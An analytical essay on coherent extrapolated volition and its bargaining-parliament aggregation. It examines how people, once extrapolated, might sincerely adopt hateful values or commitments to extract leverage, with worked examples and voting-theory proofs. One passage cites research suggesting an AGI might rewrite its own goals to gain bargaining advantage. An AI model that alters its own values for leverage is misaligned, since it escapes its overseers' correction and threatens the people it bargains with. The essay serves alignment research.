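# Would extrapolated people take up extreme values again to gain bargaining power?

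## How extrapolation and bargaining fit together

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what an AI far more capable than any human should do, assuming its builders could make it do whatever they chose. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and act on what those wishes have in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed CEV in 2004. He didn't want programmers to write their own moral principles into the AI, because those principles might be mistaken. He also didn't want the AI to grant requests as stated, because people often ask for things they would regret.

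Anyone building such a system has two tasks. The first is to describe what each person would want after all that learning and thinking. The second is to turn billions of descriptions, which will conflict in places, into a single course of action. This requires a rule for settling conflicts, which may give more influence to people who care intensely or who would be dangerous to disappoint. Someone who knew the rule might then have a reason to become that kind of person. Without some tools from both tasks, it is hard even to state the question of whether the improved versions of people in CEV would act on that reason.

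### Extrapolating a person

Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea on Arbital, begins with a friend who asks for orange juice. There is none in the refrigerator, but there is lemonade. The helper reasons that the friend would want lemonade if they knew this, and brings it. To do so, the helper takes a model of the friend's mind, corrects one belief in it, and works out what the friend would then want. This is an example of extrapolation, which means working out what a person would want with more knowledge, more reflection and better self-control. Yudkowsky's original essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), has a similar case with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

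The later statement sets three conditions. The AI should ask what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, if they could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and if they knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control or a better ability to modify themselves. The lemonade example needs only the condition about knowledge. For the condition about arguments, Yudkowsky imagines someone who is set on revenge against a rival family but would change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. For the condition about self-knowledge, he imagines someone who campaigns against green shoes, believing they do it out of goodness, but would stop after seeing a printout of their own bitterness.

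So extrapolation can remove values as well as correct factual mistakes. In a darker example from the 2004 essay, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he must because Steve hurts people. His real motive is that he hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. This depends on Fred already holding a belief that condemns his hatred. Someone whose cruelty agrees with everything else they believe might keep it, so the example doesn't show that extrapolation would remove most cruel wishes.

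We can distinguish three stages. The first is the actual person, with their current beliefs and grudges. The second is extrapolation, which produces an idealized person, a hypothetical better-informed version of the actual one. The third is aggregation, in which a rule turns many idealized people's values into one decision. In the 2004 essay, the last two stages overlap a little, because extrapolation also covers what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", which means simulating how they would influence one another. The three later conditions apply to one person at a time, so they separate the stages more cleanly.

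### The parliament

Yudkowsky originally proposed that, at the aggregation stage, the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. He supposes that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that, but it would leave pizza toppings alone because people would still disagree about them. In his account, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so coherence is not a majority vote. But this account doesn't specify how to weigh strength against numbers. Arbital points to an idea from moral philosophy that is closer to a procedure.

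The philosopher Nick Bostrom had been working on a different problem, which was how one person should act when they don't know which moral theory is correct. In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), he proposed imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain, trade support across issues and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. If egoism held 90% of the seats and utilitarianism 10%, the person would live mostly for themselves but might give some income to research on preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would use their few votes on the issues they care about most.

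Ordinary voting would spoil this, because a bloc with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if a lottery would settle the matter, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact the parliament adopts whichever option got the most votes, "unbeknownst to the delegates". Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, gave the idea its first full write-up and kept the imagined lottery. They argue that if delegates believe in the lottery, every vote changes what everyone can expect, so even a large majority has reason to offer a small minority something in return for a more agreeable vote. They grant that real politicians would see through the deception, but the theorist can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know about it.

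Yudkowsky's later statement of CEV also uses a parliament, but one that represents people instead of theories. Each idealized person has a delegate in a simulated negotiation, which lets minorities protect what matters most to them. Vegans, for example, would not need to seize control of the AI to keep animals safe. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world of plenty, while vegans would care a great deal, so vegans' delegates could concentrate their influence on that issue. Representing people does create a complication that the philosophers' version lacks. An idealized person who knows everything the AI knows would know that there is no lottery. The pretence that there is one therefore has to be a rule for how the delegate negotiates, not a gap in the person's knowledge.

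What the pretence does is fix a baseline, meaning what each party can assume it will get if no agreement is reached. Bargaining theorists call this the disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explain why so much hangs on it. A deal is a contender only if it leaves no party worse off than the disagreement point would, and a party with little to gain from a deal bargains from strength. In Bostrom's parliament, delegates who fail to agree will each vote for their own favourite, and each expects that vote to win with a probability equal to its share. For a parliament of n equal delegates, the baseline for any one person is

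(1/n) × (the sum, over all n delegates, of how good that delegate's favourite option is for this person).

That is what the person could expect if somebody drew one delegate at random and let them decide everything, which is why it is called the "random-dictator baseline". Newberry and Ord dislike the word "dictator" for their own method, since bargaining comes first and a ballot may well go to a compromise. Their objection fairly describes the final vote, but it doesn't change the baseline, which is defined as what the delegates expect if bargaining fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider two other baselines, one where every party gets its worst available result and one set by a fixed outcome such as doing nothing.

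### What a sincere fanatic gains

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg, who studies proposed goals for powerful AI, found that this baseline has a bad consequence when the delegates represent people instead of theories. He makes conditions as favorable to the parliament as he can by assuming that every extrapolation succeeds, every delegate represents its person perfectly, and there is a single vote, on what successor AI to build. A small number of the people are fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt these heretics as much as possible, but would give up a small chance of this maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.

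Without a deal, the fanatics' delegates will vote for maximum punishment, because a few votes seem to give them a small chance of getting it. The heretics' delegates must treat that chance as real, and they can respond only by offering something the fanatics prefer, such as the lesser punishment. If most heretics think a small chance of the maximum punishment is worse than a near-certainty of the lesser one, their delegates will vote for the lesser one, and it will win by a landslide. The lesser punishment can still be severe, since Cederborg requires only that a clever AI could think of something far worse.

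Yudkowsky accepted the point, and in 2023 he added a note to the Arbital page with figures that make it easy to check. Take 100 delegates with equal votes. For ordinary people heaven is worth +1, hell is worth −100, and a future with neither is worth 0. One delegate represents somebody who would create hell for everyone else. If talks fail, the other 99 expect heaven with probability 0.99 and hell with probability 0.01:

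0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99 would do better to give the minority the entire future, as long as it did them no harm, than to let the talks fail. Yudkowsky says such a minority "can steal the entire future".

The result depends heavily on hell's value of −100. Yudkowsky uses the term "negative skew" for the fact that the same resources can do an ordinary person far more harm than good. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, the baseline would be 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the majority would give up at most 2% of heaven to be rid of the threat. In general, if fanatics make up a fraction p of the delegates and hell is h times as bad as heaven is good, the others will concede up to p(1 + h) of heaven. If hell is at −100 and one delegate in a thousand is a fanatic, the fanatics could get about a tenth of heaven.

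These figures are the most the majority would give up. What it actually gives up depends on the bargaining and on how little the fanatic would settle for. Suppose the fanatic values hell for the others at 1, heaven for the others at 0, and harmless ownership of everything at 0.5. The fanatic's baseline is then 0.01, and 2% of the resources would be enough to match it. If harmless ownership of everything is worth only 0.02 to the fanatic, matching the baseline takes half of the resources. So the majority has to give up more when the fanatic is more devoted to cruelty, and also when what the fanatic wants is more horrible. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues more generally that the more harm someone wants to inflict, the more power they get over what the AI does. Leverage here means the extra influence a party gains over the outcome from having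 a certain value or commitment.

This leverage is odd because the danger behind it is imaginary. The parliament adopts the option with the most votes, so if the 99 refused every offer and all voted for heaven, heaven would certainly win. They concede only because the rules require them to negotiate as though the lottery were real. Bostrom introduced the pretended lottery because without it, as Cederborg points out, any solid majority of 51% could do whatever it liked to the other 49%.

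According to Cederborg, the flaw went unnoticed for so long because it hardly matters in the parliament's original setting. A person torn between utilitarianism and egoism is very unlikely to give any credence to a theory that demands the torment of the other theories, whereas among billions of people some will want to hurt others. Newberry and Ord list resistance to fanaticism among the model's merits, because a theory cannot gain influence just by treating more situations as high-stakes. That defence guards against a party that inflates its own stakes, but Cederborg's fanatics benefit from how much everyone else has at stake.

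Yudkowsky concluded that the finding is more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. Cederborg would go further and have the AI disregard a preference about another person unless it expresses concern for her or she approves of counting it. The finding applies to sincere fanatics, who hold an extreme value for its own sake and would keep it after reflection. How many of them there would be is an open question. Cederborg assumes they exist, and the case of Fred and Steve suggests that extrapolation would remove much ordinary hatred.

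Yudkowsky restricts it in this way. His note concerns agents who want to wreck what others value "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic", and he repeats the qualification a few lines later. The restriction matters in this parliament because a delegate represents what its person really wants. If the person only pretends to want hell, the delegate will vote for something else when there is no deal, so the pretence adds no chance of hell to the baseline. Bostrom also hoped to rule out this sort of bluffing. In a comment reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion of the model, he wrote that the imaginary parliamentarians should not engage in blackmail, though he had no full specification of what this meant. A sincere fanatic's delegate doesn't need blackmail, because it would honestly vote for hell.

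People can acquire a value for tactical reasons and then hold it sincerely, a possibility the discussion so far has left out by treating values as either "genuine" or "tactical". The idealized people of CEV seem unusually well placed to do this. They know everything the AI knows, presumably including the aggregation rule, and they can modify themselves better than anyone alive. An idealized person with no wish to harm anyone might see that a genuine wish for hell would bring leverage, and come to have that wish for this reason.

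## The argument that idealized people would adopt extreme values again

If an idealized person can come to want hell because wanting it pays, an AI may gain little by removing such wishes from the actual person first. The idealized person could simply take them up again. The pieces of this argument come from forum comments on CEV, from the economics of bargaining and from philosophers' work on nuclear deterrence, and it takes some reconstruction to join them. Joined, they give five premises:

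1. The idealized person knows the aggregation rule.
2. They can change their own values, or bind themselves to a course of action.
3. They still pursue their own ends, and will choose what to value if the choice serves those ends.
4. The outcome depends on the values or commitments they have when the AI reads them.
5. The rule gives more influence to some values that they don't yet have.

If all five premises are true, the idealized person will take up one of the rewarded values or commitments before the AI reads them. An extreme value or commitment that someone takes up because of its expected effect on the aggregation is a strategic stance. Re-adoption happens when the idealized person takes up such a stance after extrapolation or a filter has removed any earlier one. None of the premises is about what the actual person was like, so an input filter, a rule that removes or discounts strategic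 stances in the actual person before extrapolation begins, would not make any of them false.

There are four main replies, and each must reject a premise on the list. People who trust an input filter must reject the premise about timing, because the filter is enough only if the AI counts the cleaned-up values regardless of what the idealized person later does to them. Others would keep strategy out of the extrapolation by hiding the rule from the idealized person or deleting any reasoning about it, which removes either the knowledge or the motive. A third group would remove the reward by changing the rule so that extreme values gain nothing. Finally, those who expect rational agents to hold back accept that extreme values would be rewarded, but doubt that someone who pursued their own ends well would adopt them.

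### What the definition of CEV grants

The first premise follows from the definition of CEV, since people who know everything the AI knows also know the rule it applies. Yudkowsky evidently expects them to notice such rules. In one version of his proposal on Arbital, the people who contributed to the project get an up-or-down vote on everyone's extrapolated wishes. He adds that if an extrapolated person worries about this check, the AI should delete the worry, because otherwise the check could influence the extrapolation. He wouldn't need that instruction if idealized people couldn't learn about the procedure or wouldn't respond to it.

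The definition's condition about self-control and self-modification also supplies the second premise. Someone who can remove their own bitterness, like the campaigner against green shoes, can presumably also add it. Arbital concedes that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. Adopting a value strategically is an awkward case, because the part of a person that calculates rewrites the part that cares.

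The definition is less explicit about when the AI should read people's values. The AI might read them before people have modified themselves, but it would then miss the improvements that the condition about self-modification is meant to capture. If it waits for those improvements, it will also pick up tactical changes, unless somebody finds a way to separate the two.

The random-dictator baseline rewards people for adopting extreme values, and many other bargaining rules may too. Armstrong (2013) argues in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that, given a few assumptions, liars can exploit any bargaining system in some situations. The system would treat someone who really acquired the value the same way as a liar who pretends to have it.

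The remaining premise, about motive, is the hardest to believe because people would have to deliberately become worse by their own standards. To judge it, we need to be clear about what they would be doing.

### Lying, binding and changing

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. He could lie, but a seller who knew him well wouldn't believe him. He could also make an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so he would refuse. Once the seller has seen the contract, he can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Alternatively, if the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the house would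 then be worth only $16,000 to him.

The lie misreports the buyer's valuation of the house, and the bet binds him without changing it. Moving his business does change what the house is worth to him, but Schelling points out that this is unprofitable, because he ends up paying $16,000 for a house worth $16,000. He gains nothing because he has changed his circumstances along with his valuation. If he could instead take a pill that stopped him minding a long journey to work, the house would still be near his business, and buying it for $16,000 would be a gain of $4,000 by his original values. A change of values can therefore benefit someone by their original values, even if they see no gain by their new ones.

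An AI that reads minds perfectly would catch the lie, but it couldn't defeat the bet or the pill this way, because neither involves a falsehood. Schelling asks what there is left to fool anyone about when each side knows everything about the other, and he advises a buyer who wants to convince a seller of a limit to "make it true". Perfect mind-reading even helps, because, as he notes, a commitment is a needless loss of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. Real negotiators go to great trouble to make their commitments visible. Union officials, for instance, may stir up their own members before wage talks so that the employer can see they couldn't settle for less. An idealized person dealing with a mind-reading AI gets the same visibility without that effort.

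The pill has another advantage over the bet, because the seller cannot pay anyone to release the buyer from his own tastes. With the bet, the seller could end the commitment by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes threats from warnings. If I say that I will do something unless you give way, I am making a threat if doing it would be worse for both of us, and giving a warning if it would be worse for you but not for me. Binding myself to carry out a threat makes it believable but leaves it a threat, whereas changing my values so that I would enjoy carrying it out turns it into a warning. A rule that bans threats might not prevent this change of values, because the threat would already have become a warning by the time the AI checked.

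### Why someone might choose to become worse

Schelling thought that people do sometimes change their values for advantage. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960), he passes on a report that patients in mental hospitals seem to cultivate values that make them harder to threaten and better at coercing others. A patient who doesn't mind cutting his own arm can pressure the staff in a way that a more careful patient can't. Schelling says that the report is second-hand and that the patients may do this by instinct, but he concludes more generally that it can be perfectly rational to wish oneself "not altogether rational".

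Parfit used the idea to argue that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In his example, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. Refusing is dangerous, but so is giving in, since the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being identified. The man has a drug that will briefly make him very irrational. He takes it, and soon he is asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee. Parfit argues that, on any plausible theory of rationality, the man should take the drug, even though he will then act irrationally. He calls this "rational irrationality".

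The philosopher David Gauthier objected that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, so the drugged man does nothing irrational. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied with a version of the case in which the robber sees the man swallow the drug and knows what it does. The man doesn't need to behave madly to convince the robber, but he still burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It is hard to believe that this is rational merely because taking the drug was. Parfit's position seems to me more convincing, but the argument for re-adoption doesn't depend on which of them is right, since both agree that taking the drug makes sense.

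The robbery is a defensive case, but people can use the same trick for gain. Parfit imagines a world in which nobody can deceive anyone and nobody ever does what they believe will be worse for themselves. He says I would benefit in that world from becoming someone who always carries out threats, and from announcing it. If a joint project needed my help, I could refuse to take part unless I got the largest share, and the others would give in. Someone with a bomb could enslave his neighbour. The neighbour could escape by becoming, just as visibly, someone who ignores threats, so the advantage may not last. Idealized people whose minds are open to the AI would live in something close to this world. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that an artificial general intelligence might have a similar reason to change its own goals, because this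 could help it cooperate and bargain.

The argument so far concerns what would serve a person's ends, and someone with good ends might still refuse on moral grounds. But the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. In his example, a country can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. Bluffing is likely to fail, because leaks or spies would expose it. Yet if the attack came, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and might end the human race.

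But a rational and good leader can't form this intention. A rational person doesn't intend to do what they see conclusive reasons against, and a good person treats moral reasons as conclusive. So leaders who want to do the right thing must first make themselves less good. Kavka compares this to handing control of the weapons to somebody vengeful or to an automatic machine, except that the vengeful agent is the leader's own future self. Leaders can't change themselves this way by willpower alone. They would have to start a process that changes them, such as a programme of re-education, much as a lazy student might enrol at a good college hoping to pick up the habits of harder-working classmates.

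He also argues that if someone is already partly corrupt, and their corruption prevents the disaster, it would be wrong for them to reform. So someone who began with a hatred that gave them leverage might, partway through extrapolation, see a moral reason to keep the hatred.

Kavka expected few real situations to meet his conditions, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative. Bluffing wouldn't work if a mind-reading AI did the extrapolation, but his other conditions are harder to meet. He relies on the principle that we should do whatever is most useful when a very great deal is at stake. He applies it only where the alternative is great harm and serious injustice, and where the risk of doing something inherently evil is small. Someone who merely wants a larger share of the future doesn't meet these conditions.

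The argument might apply to someone who foresees an atrocity. Arbital discusses the possibility that 90% of people, however well the AI extrapolated them, would favour a world where they could create artificial people and hurt them, and would enjoy this power enough to override the other 10% even in a parliament. An idealized member of that minority might see that wanting to torment the majority would give her enough leverage to stop them. She would become cruel out of concern for the victims. *Devil's Bargains*, an essay on the paradoxes of deterrence, holds more generally that when someone's ends are good and urgent enough, what serves those ends is also what morality requires.

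Not everybody would do this. Many people believe it is always wrong to make oneself less virtuous, and Kavka admits that this belief seems fundamental to how we think about morality. He also suspects that good people don't corrupt themselves easily, and that we might most admire someone who sincerely tried to and failed. A person whose own ends include avoiding cruelty may serve those ends by declining the leverage. So the premise about motive is too strong if it covers every idealized person, but it doesn't have to, because one person was enough in the parliament of 100.

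### Whether anyone can take up a value at will

Having a good reason to want something doesn't make you want it. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, the money will arrive in the morning, and you are then free to change your mind. You know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to, so you can't intend to drink it, even though you would gladly endure a day's illness for the money.

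Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. They depend on our reasons for acting, as beliefs depend on evidence, and a reward for having an intention isn't a reason for doing the thing intended. According to the later paper *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely though not universally agree that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form such an intention just by deciding to. The same difficulty should apply to values. Leverage is a reason to have a wish for hell, but it doesn't make hell attractive. If idealized people had to acquire the wish by an effort of will, most of them would probably fail.

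But the billionaire's contract forbids you from hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, making yourself forget the relevant facts, or arranging outside incentives, such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink. Kavka has to forbid these because they might work. CEV has no such rules, and it gives idealized people a better ability to modify themselves than any hypnotist could offer, so they could edit their own motives without first finding hell attractive.

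Another difference is that the puzzle depends on your being free to back out in the afternoon. An idealized person has no chance to reconsider, because a delegate acts on their values once the AI has read them. The delegate is like the automatic machine that a country might hand its weapons to.

But self-modification has limits too. Parfit considers people who pay hypnotists to give them a useful false belief, for example that they are healthy. He observes that the hypnotists must also make them forget having paid, because they would stop believing they were healthy if they remembered why they believed it. Idealized people know too much to forget this way, so they couldn't keep up a hatred that rested on a convenient falsehood, such as that everyone else had committed some terrible crime.

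A desire may be more durable than a belief. One of Parfit's characters, Kate, wants above all to make her books as good as possible, and often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She believes that only her own happiness is good for her, so she thinks these bouts of work are irrational. But she also knows that her life would be duller without the desire, so she keeps it. Her case shows that someone can understand exactly how a desire affects them, disapprove of some of what it makes them do, and still have it. However, Kate didn't adopt the desire for its effects, and wanting to write well is much easier to live with than wanting to torture people. It remains uncertain whether a wish for hell could survive without any belief that hell is deserved, and this weakens the argument for re-adoption.

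### The 1% case without a fanatic

Suppose these obstacles can be overcome, and the parliament of 100 with its pretended lottery has no fanatics. As before, 99 people value heaven at +1, hell at −100, and a harmless future that is no use to them at 0. The last person, Ruth, is kind but has an unusual wish to leave the universe beyond Earth wild. For her, leaving all of its resources wild is worth 1, using them all for heaven is worth 0.5, and hell is worth −100. Assume that a mixture is worth the average of its parts.

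If Ruth is honest, she can expect

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

without a deal, and each of the others can expect 0.99. The only division that leaves nobody worse off keeps 1% of the resources wild.

For anyone who doesn't already hate, adopting plain hatred is a poor way to gain bargaining power. If Ruth turned herself into a fanatic like those in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, she would gain plenty of leverage, but her delegate would use it to get what the fanatic wants. The AI would end up punishing people whom the original Ruth wished well, and it might leave nothing wild.

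She would do better to imitate Steve, another of Cederborg's characters. Steve wants everyone else punished, but he will agree not to vote for punishment in return for a bonus that hurts nobody, such as extra resources or more say over distant galaxies. The more severe the punishment he wants, the bigger the bonus he gets. Cederborg presents Steve's hatred as real, and uses him to show that the parliament rewards hatred even when nobody ends up suffering. Using Steve as a model for someone who doesn't yet hate anybody goes beyond Cederborg's example.

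Ruth might redesign herself as follows. Hell for the others is now worth 1 to her, heaven is worth 0, and leaving everything wild is worth 1/80. She gives no value to any lesser punishment, so that nobody can buy her off with a little cruelty. Without a deal, her delegate will vote for hell, which the negotiators must treat as a 1% chance. That chance is worth 0.01 to the new Ruth, so she won't accept less than

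0.01 ÷ (1/80) = 0.8

of the resources. The others are back at the −0.01 of Yudkowsky's example, and would rather give up everything than let the talks fail. At least 80% of the resources stay wild and nobody goes to hell. By her original values, Ruth has gone from 0.505 to at least 0.9.

Like the sincere fanatic, she would get less if her hatred were milder. But if she valued leaving everything wild less than a hundredth as much as hell, even the whole future wouldn't satisfy her, so no harmless deal would be possible.

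The redesign also lets Ruth threaten everyone else at little risk, because she knows that the lottery is only a pretence. Kavka's country, by contrast, may really retaliate if it fails to deter an attack. If Ruth's talks broke down, heaven would still win, and the outcome would be worth 0.5 to her original self, only 0.005 less than if she had been honest. By her original values, the plan is worth trying if it has more than about a 1% chance of success. If the lottery were real, failure would be worth −0.505 and she would need a chance of about 72%.

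Ruth could keep her kind values and take the less drastic step of committing her delegate to vote for hell unless 80% of the resources stayed wild. Kavka observes that such intentions are self-defeating in a useful way, since if they work, there is never an occasion to act on them. In this parliament, though, the commitment would probably achieve nothing, because Ruth still wouldn't want hell and her delegate would vote accordingly. A rule that respects values but ignores commitments therefore pushes people towards changing their values.

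These figures assume that nobody else tries the same strategy, and they use a baseline that Yudkowsky has since rejected. Under those assumptions, an idealized person can gain by becoming hateful, even if they start with no hatred for a filter to remove.

Ruth changes before the negotiation starts, but the change could also come later. In an online discussion of Bostrom's parliament, one participant suggested that delegates might trade changes to their own preferences instead of promises about votes. Suppose one delegate cares a great deal about the first of two issues and slightly about the second, while another has the opposite priorities. Each could agree to change its preference on the issue it cares less about, so that both sincerely favour the same package. The participant described this as a form of persuasion, and both delegates gain from it. But a delegate that can change its preferences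 in return for a concession could presumably also change them to extract one, even after the filtering and extrapolation were complete. Under the participant's proposal, delegates would return to their original preferences after the vote, so a delegate that became hateful would only need to stay that way until then.

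## Which aggregation rules reward a change of values

Ruth gained from hatred because her parliament bargained from a random-dictator baseline. If no other rule rewarded people for changing their values, the AI's builders could choose another rule. Economists and philosophers have studied many other rules, usually asking when people can gain by lying about their values. Under a few conditions, their results also cover people who really change their values.

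### Why changing is like lying

Let u be Ruth's original values, written as a utility (a number) for each possible future, and let w be everyone else's values. The aggregation rule F takes these values and returns a future, or a lottery over futures. If Ruth presents other values v, she gets F(v, w) instead of F(u, w).

Imagine an AI that believes whatever people report. A liar who reports v still judges the result by u, so Ruth's best lie is the v that makes

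u(F(v, w))

as large as possible. Now imagine an AI that reads minds perfectly, and suppose that Ruth can rewrite her own values. She still has her old values when she decides what to become, so she judges the prospect by u. Her best change is therefore the v that makes u(F(v, w)) as large as possible, which is the same problem with the same answer.

A rule is strategy-proof when u(F(u, w)) is at least as large as u(F(v, w)) for every u, v and w. This condition is the same whether someone pretends to hold v or really adopts it. F can be as complicated as we like. In the parliament, it covers the delegates' offers, the bargaining and the final vote, because all of these follow from the values the AI reads.

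This explicit version of the equivalence is a reconstruction, but people who discussed CEV online assumed something like it. In the 2011 discussion *CEV-inspired models*, one participant objected that a proposed rule gave people an incentive to modify their utility functions. Someone replied by asking whether the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which is about dishonest voting, applied.

The equivalence assumes that the decision is final. If there are later choices to make, a liar will act on her old values, whereas someone who has changed will act on her new ones. Suppose the rule gave each person a share of the universe to run as they pleased, and gave larger shares to people who loved casinos. Ruth could pretend to love casinos and then leave her larger share wild. If she had come to love them, she would fill it with casinos. The equivalence therefore holds only if the AI carries out the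 whole decision itself, or if the new Ruth makes no later choices that the old Ruth would regret.

When this assumption fails, people can gain less by changing their values than by lying about them, but never more, because a liar could always do whatever the changed person would have done. So a rule that doesn't reward lying doesn't reward a change of values either, but a rule that rewards lying might not reward a change. The formula also counts only the outcome, so if Ruth hates the idea of being cruel, even briefly, it leaves out a drawback of changing that she would avoid by lying.

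### Armstrong's proof for two people

In the same 2011 discussion, Armstrong said that no rule could be both Pareto-optimal and safe from lying, and he soon posted a short proof for two people. A rule is Pareto-optimal if it never picks an outcome when another outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, would be better for one person and no worse for the other. Armstrong also assumes that the rule is symmetric, so two people in mirror-image positions do equally well, and that it depends only on how much each option is worth to each person.

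Each option for the two people, X and Y, is a pair of utilities, with X's first. The options are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95) and two poor ones, (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). If both people are honest, a symmetric and Pareto-optimal rule has to choose (0.95, 0.95).

Suppose Y claims that this compromise is worth only 0.4 to him, so it looks like (0.95, 0.4). The rule might now choose a lottery between the compromise and Y's favourite, (0, 1). For the real Y, that lottery mixes outcomes worth 0.95 and 1, so he does better than if he had been honest. To prevent this gain, the rule must choose the compromise itself or a lottery between it and X's favourite, (1, 0).

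In a different case, the options are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), and the honest outcome is (0.55, 0.55). This time X lies, claiming that (0.4, 0.6) is worth 0.6 to her and that (0.6, 0.4) is worth 0.95. The five options then look the same as they did after Y's lie, so the rule must treat them the same way. If Y's lie did not profit him, the rule will now choose the option that looks like (0.95, 0.4), or a lottery between that and (1, 0). That option is really (0.6, 0.4), so X gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55. Any rule of this kind must therefore reward either Y's lie or X's.

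Armstrong worked out what happens under a rule that gives both people the same utility and makes it as high as possible. After Y's lie, this rule gives (0, 1) a probability of 11/31 and the compromise a probability of 20/31, which looks like 19/31 for each person. Y really gets

(11/31) × 1 + (20/31) × 0.95 = 30/31,

or about 0.97. X's utility falls from 0.95 to 19/31, or about 0.61. So Y gains about 0.02 and costs X about 0.34. If Y had really lost interest in the compromise, the AI would have made no mistake about anybody's values, yet the original Y would have gained just as much and X would have lost just as much.

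The proof depends on Pareto-optimality. If a coin toss decided who got their favourite option, neither person would have any reason to lie. But in the first example each would then expect only 0.5, although an option worth 0.95 to both was available.

### What the voting theorems rule out

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem that covers any number of people and doesn't assume symmetry. It applies to rules that pick a single option from voters' rankings without using chance. Gibbard (1977) states in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that every such rule is manipulable, is dictatorial, or has at most two possible outcomes. A rule is manipulable if, for at least one combination of rankings, somebody can do better by submitting a false one. In a dictatorial rule, one particular voter always gets their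 favourite among the possible outcomes.

The original theorem assumes a finite number of options and lets voters rank them in any order. *A Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Public Good Economies* (Moreno and Moscoso, 2001) describes earlier extensions to infinite sets of options and adds one for people who always want more of every public good, with diminishing returns. The possible outcomes have to vary in enough directions for the result to hold. If all the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite, choosing the median favourite is strategy-proof and makes nobody a dictator. But the possible futures of a universe differ in far more than one respect.

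Gibbard's 1977 paper covers voting rules that use chance. Voters rank a finite set of options without ties, and the rule gives each option a probability. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utilities their true ranking reflects. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a probability mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or allows only two fixed options to win. One such mixture is to pick two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.

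That procedure might pick two options that everyone dislikes. Suppose the rule must never give any chance to an option when every voter prefers the same alternative. If there are at least three options, the only strategy-proof rules are then random dictatorships, in which each voter has a fixed chance of deciding alone. If the rule must also never produce a lottery when everyone would prefer the same other lottery, only ordinary dictatorships remain.

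These results are about rankings, which leave out how much people care. The parliament in CEV is supposed to take this into account, as it does for the vegans. But Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that measuring strength of feeling doesn't avoid the problem. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives the exact conditions. There are finitely many options, at least three, and each voter has a single favourite. The rule assigns a lottery to every possible combination of utilities, and an option that is everyone's favourite wins for certain. Under these conditions, a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

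Their paper also shows how much a random dictatorship can waste. In its example, a thousand voters each have a different favourite, but all put the same compromise second. The compromise has no chance of winning, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their favourite. Other strategy-proof rules exist if people's utilities can differ only in steps of some minimum size. As the steps shrink towards zero, though, these rules approach random dictatorships wherever they converge.

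*Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) proves that if a voting rule gives nobody a reason to misreport and satisfies a continuity condition, it must ignore how strongly people feel. So if a continuous rule gives vegans more say because they care more, it will in some situation reward somebody for misstating how strongly they feel.

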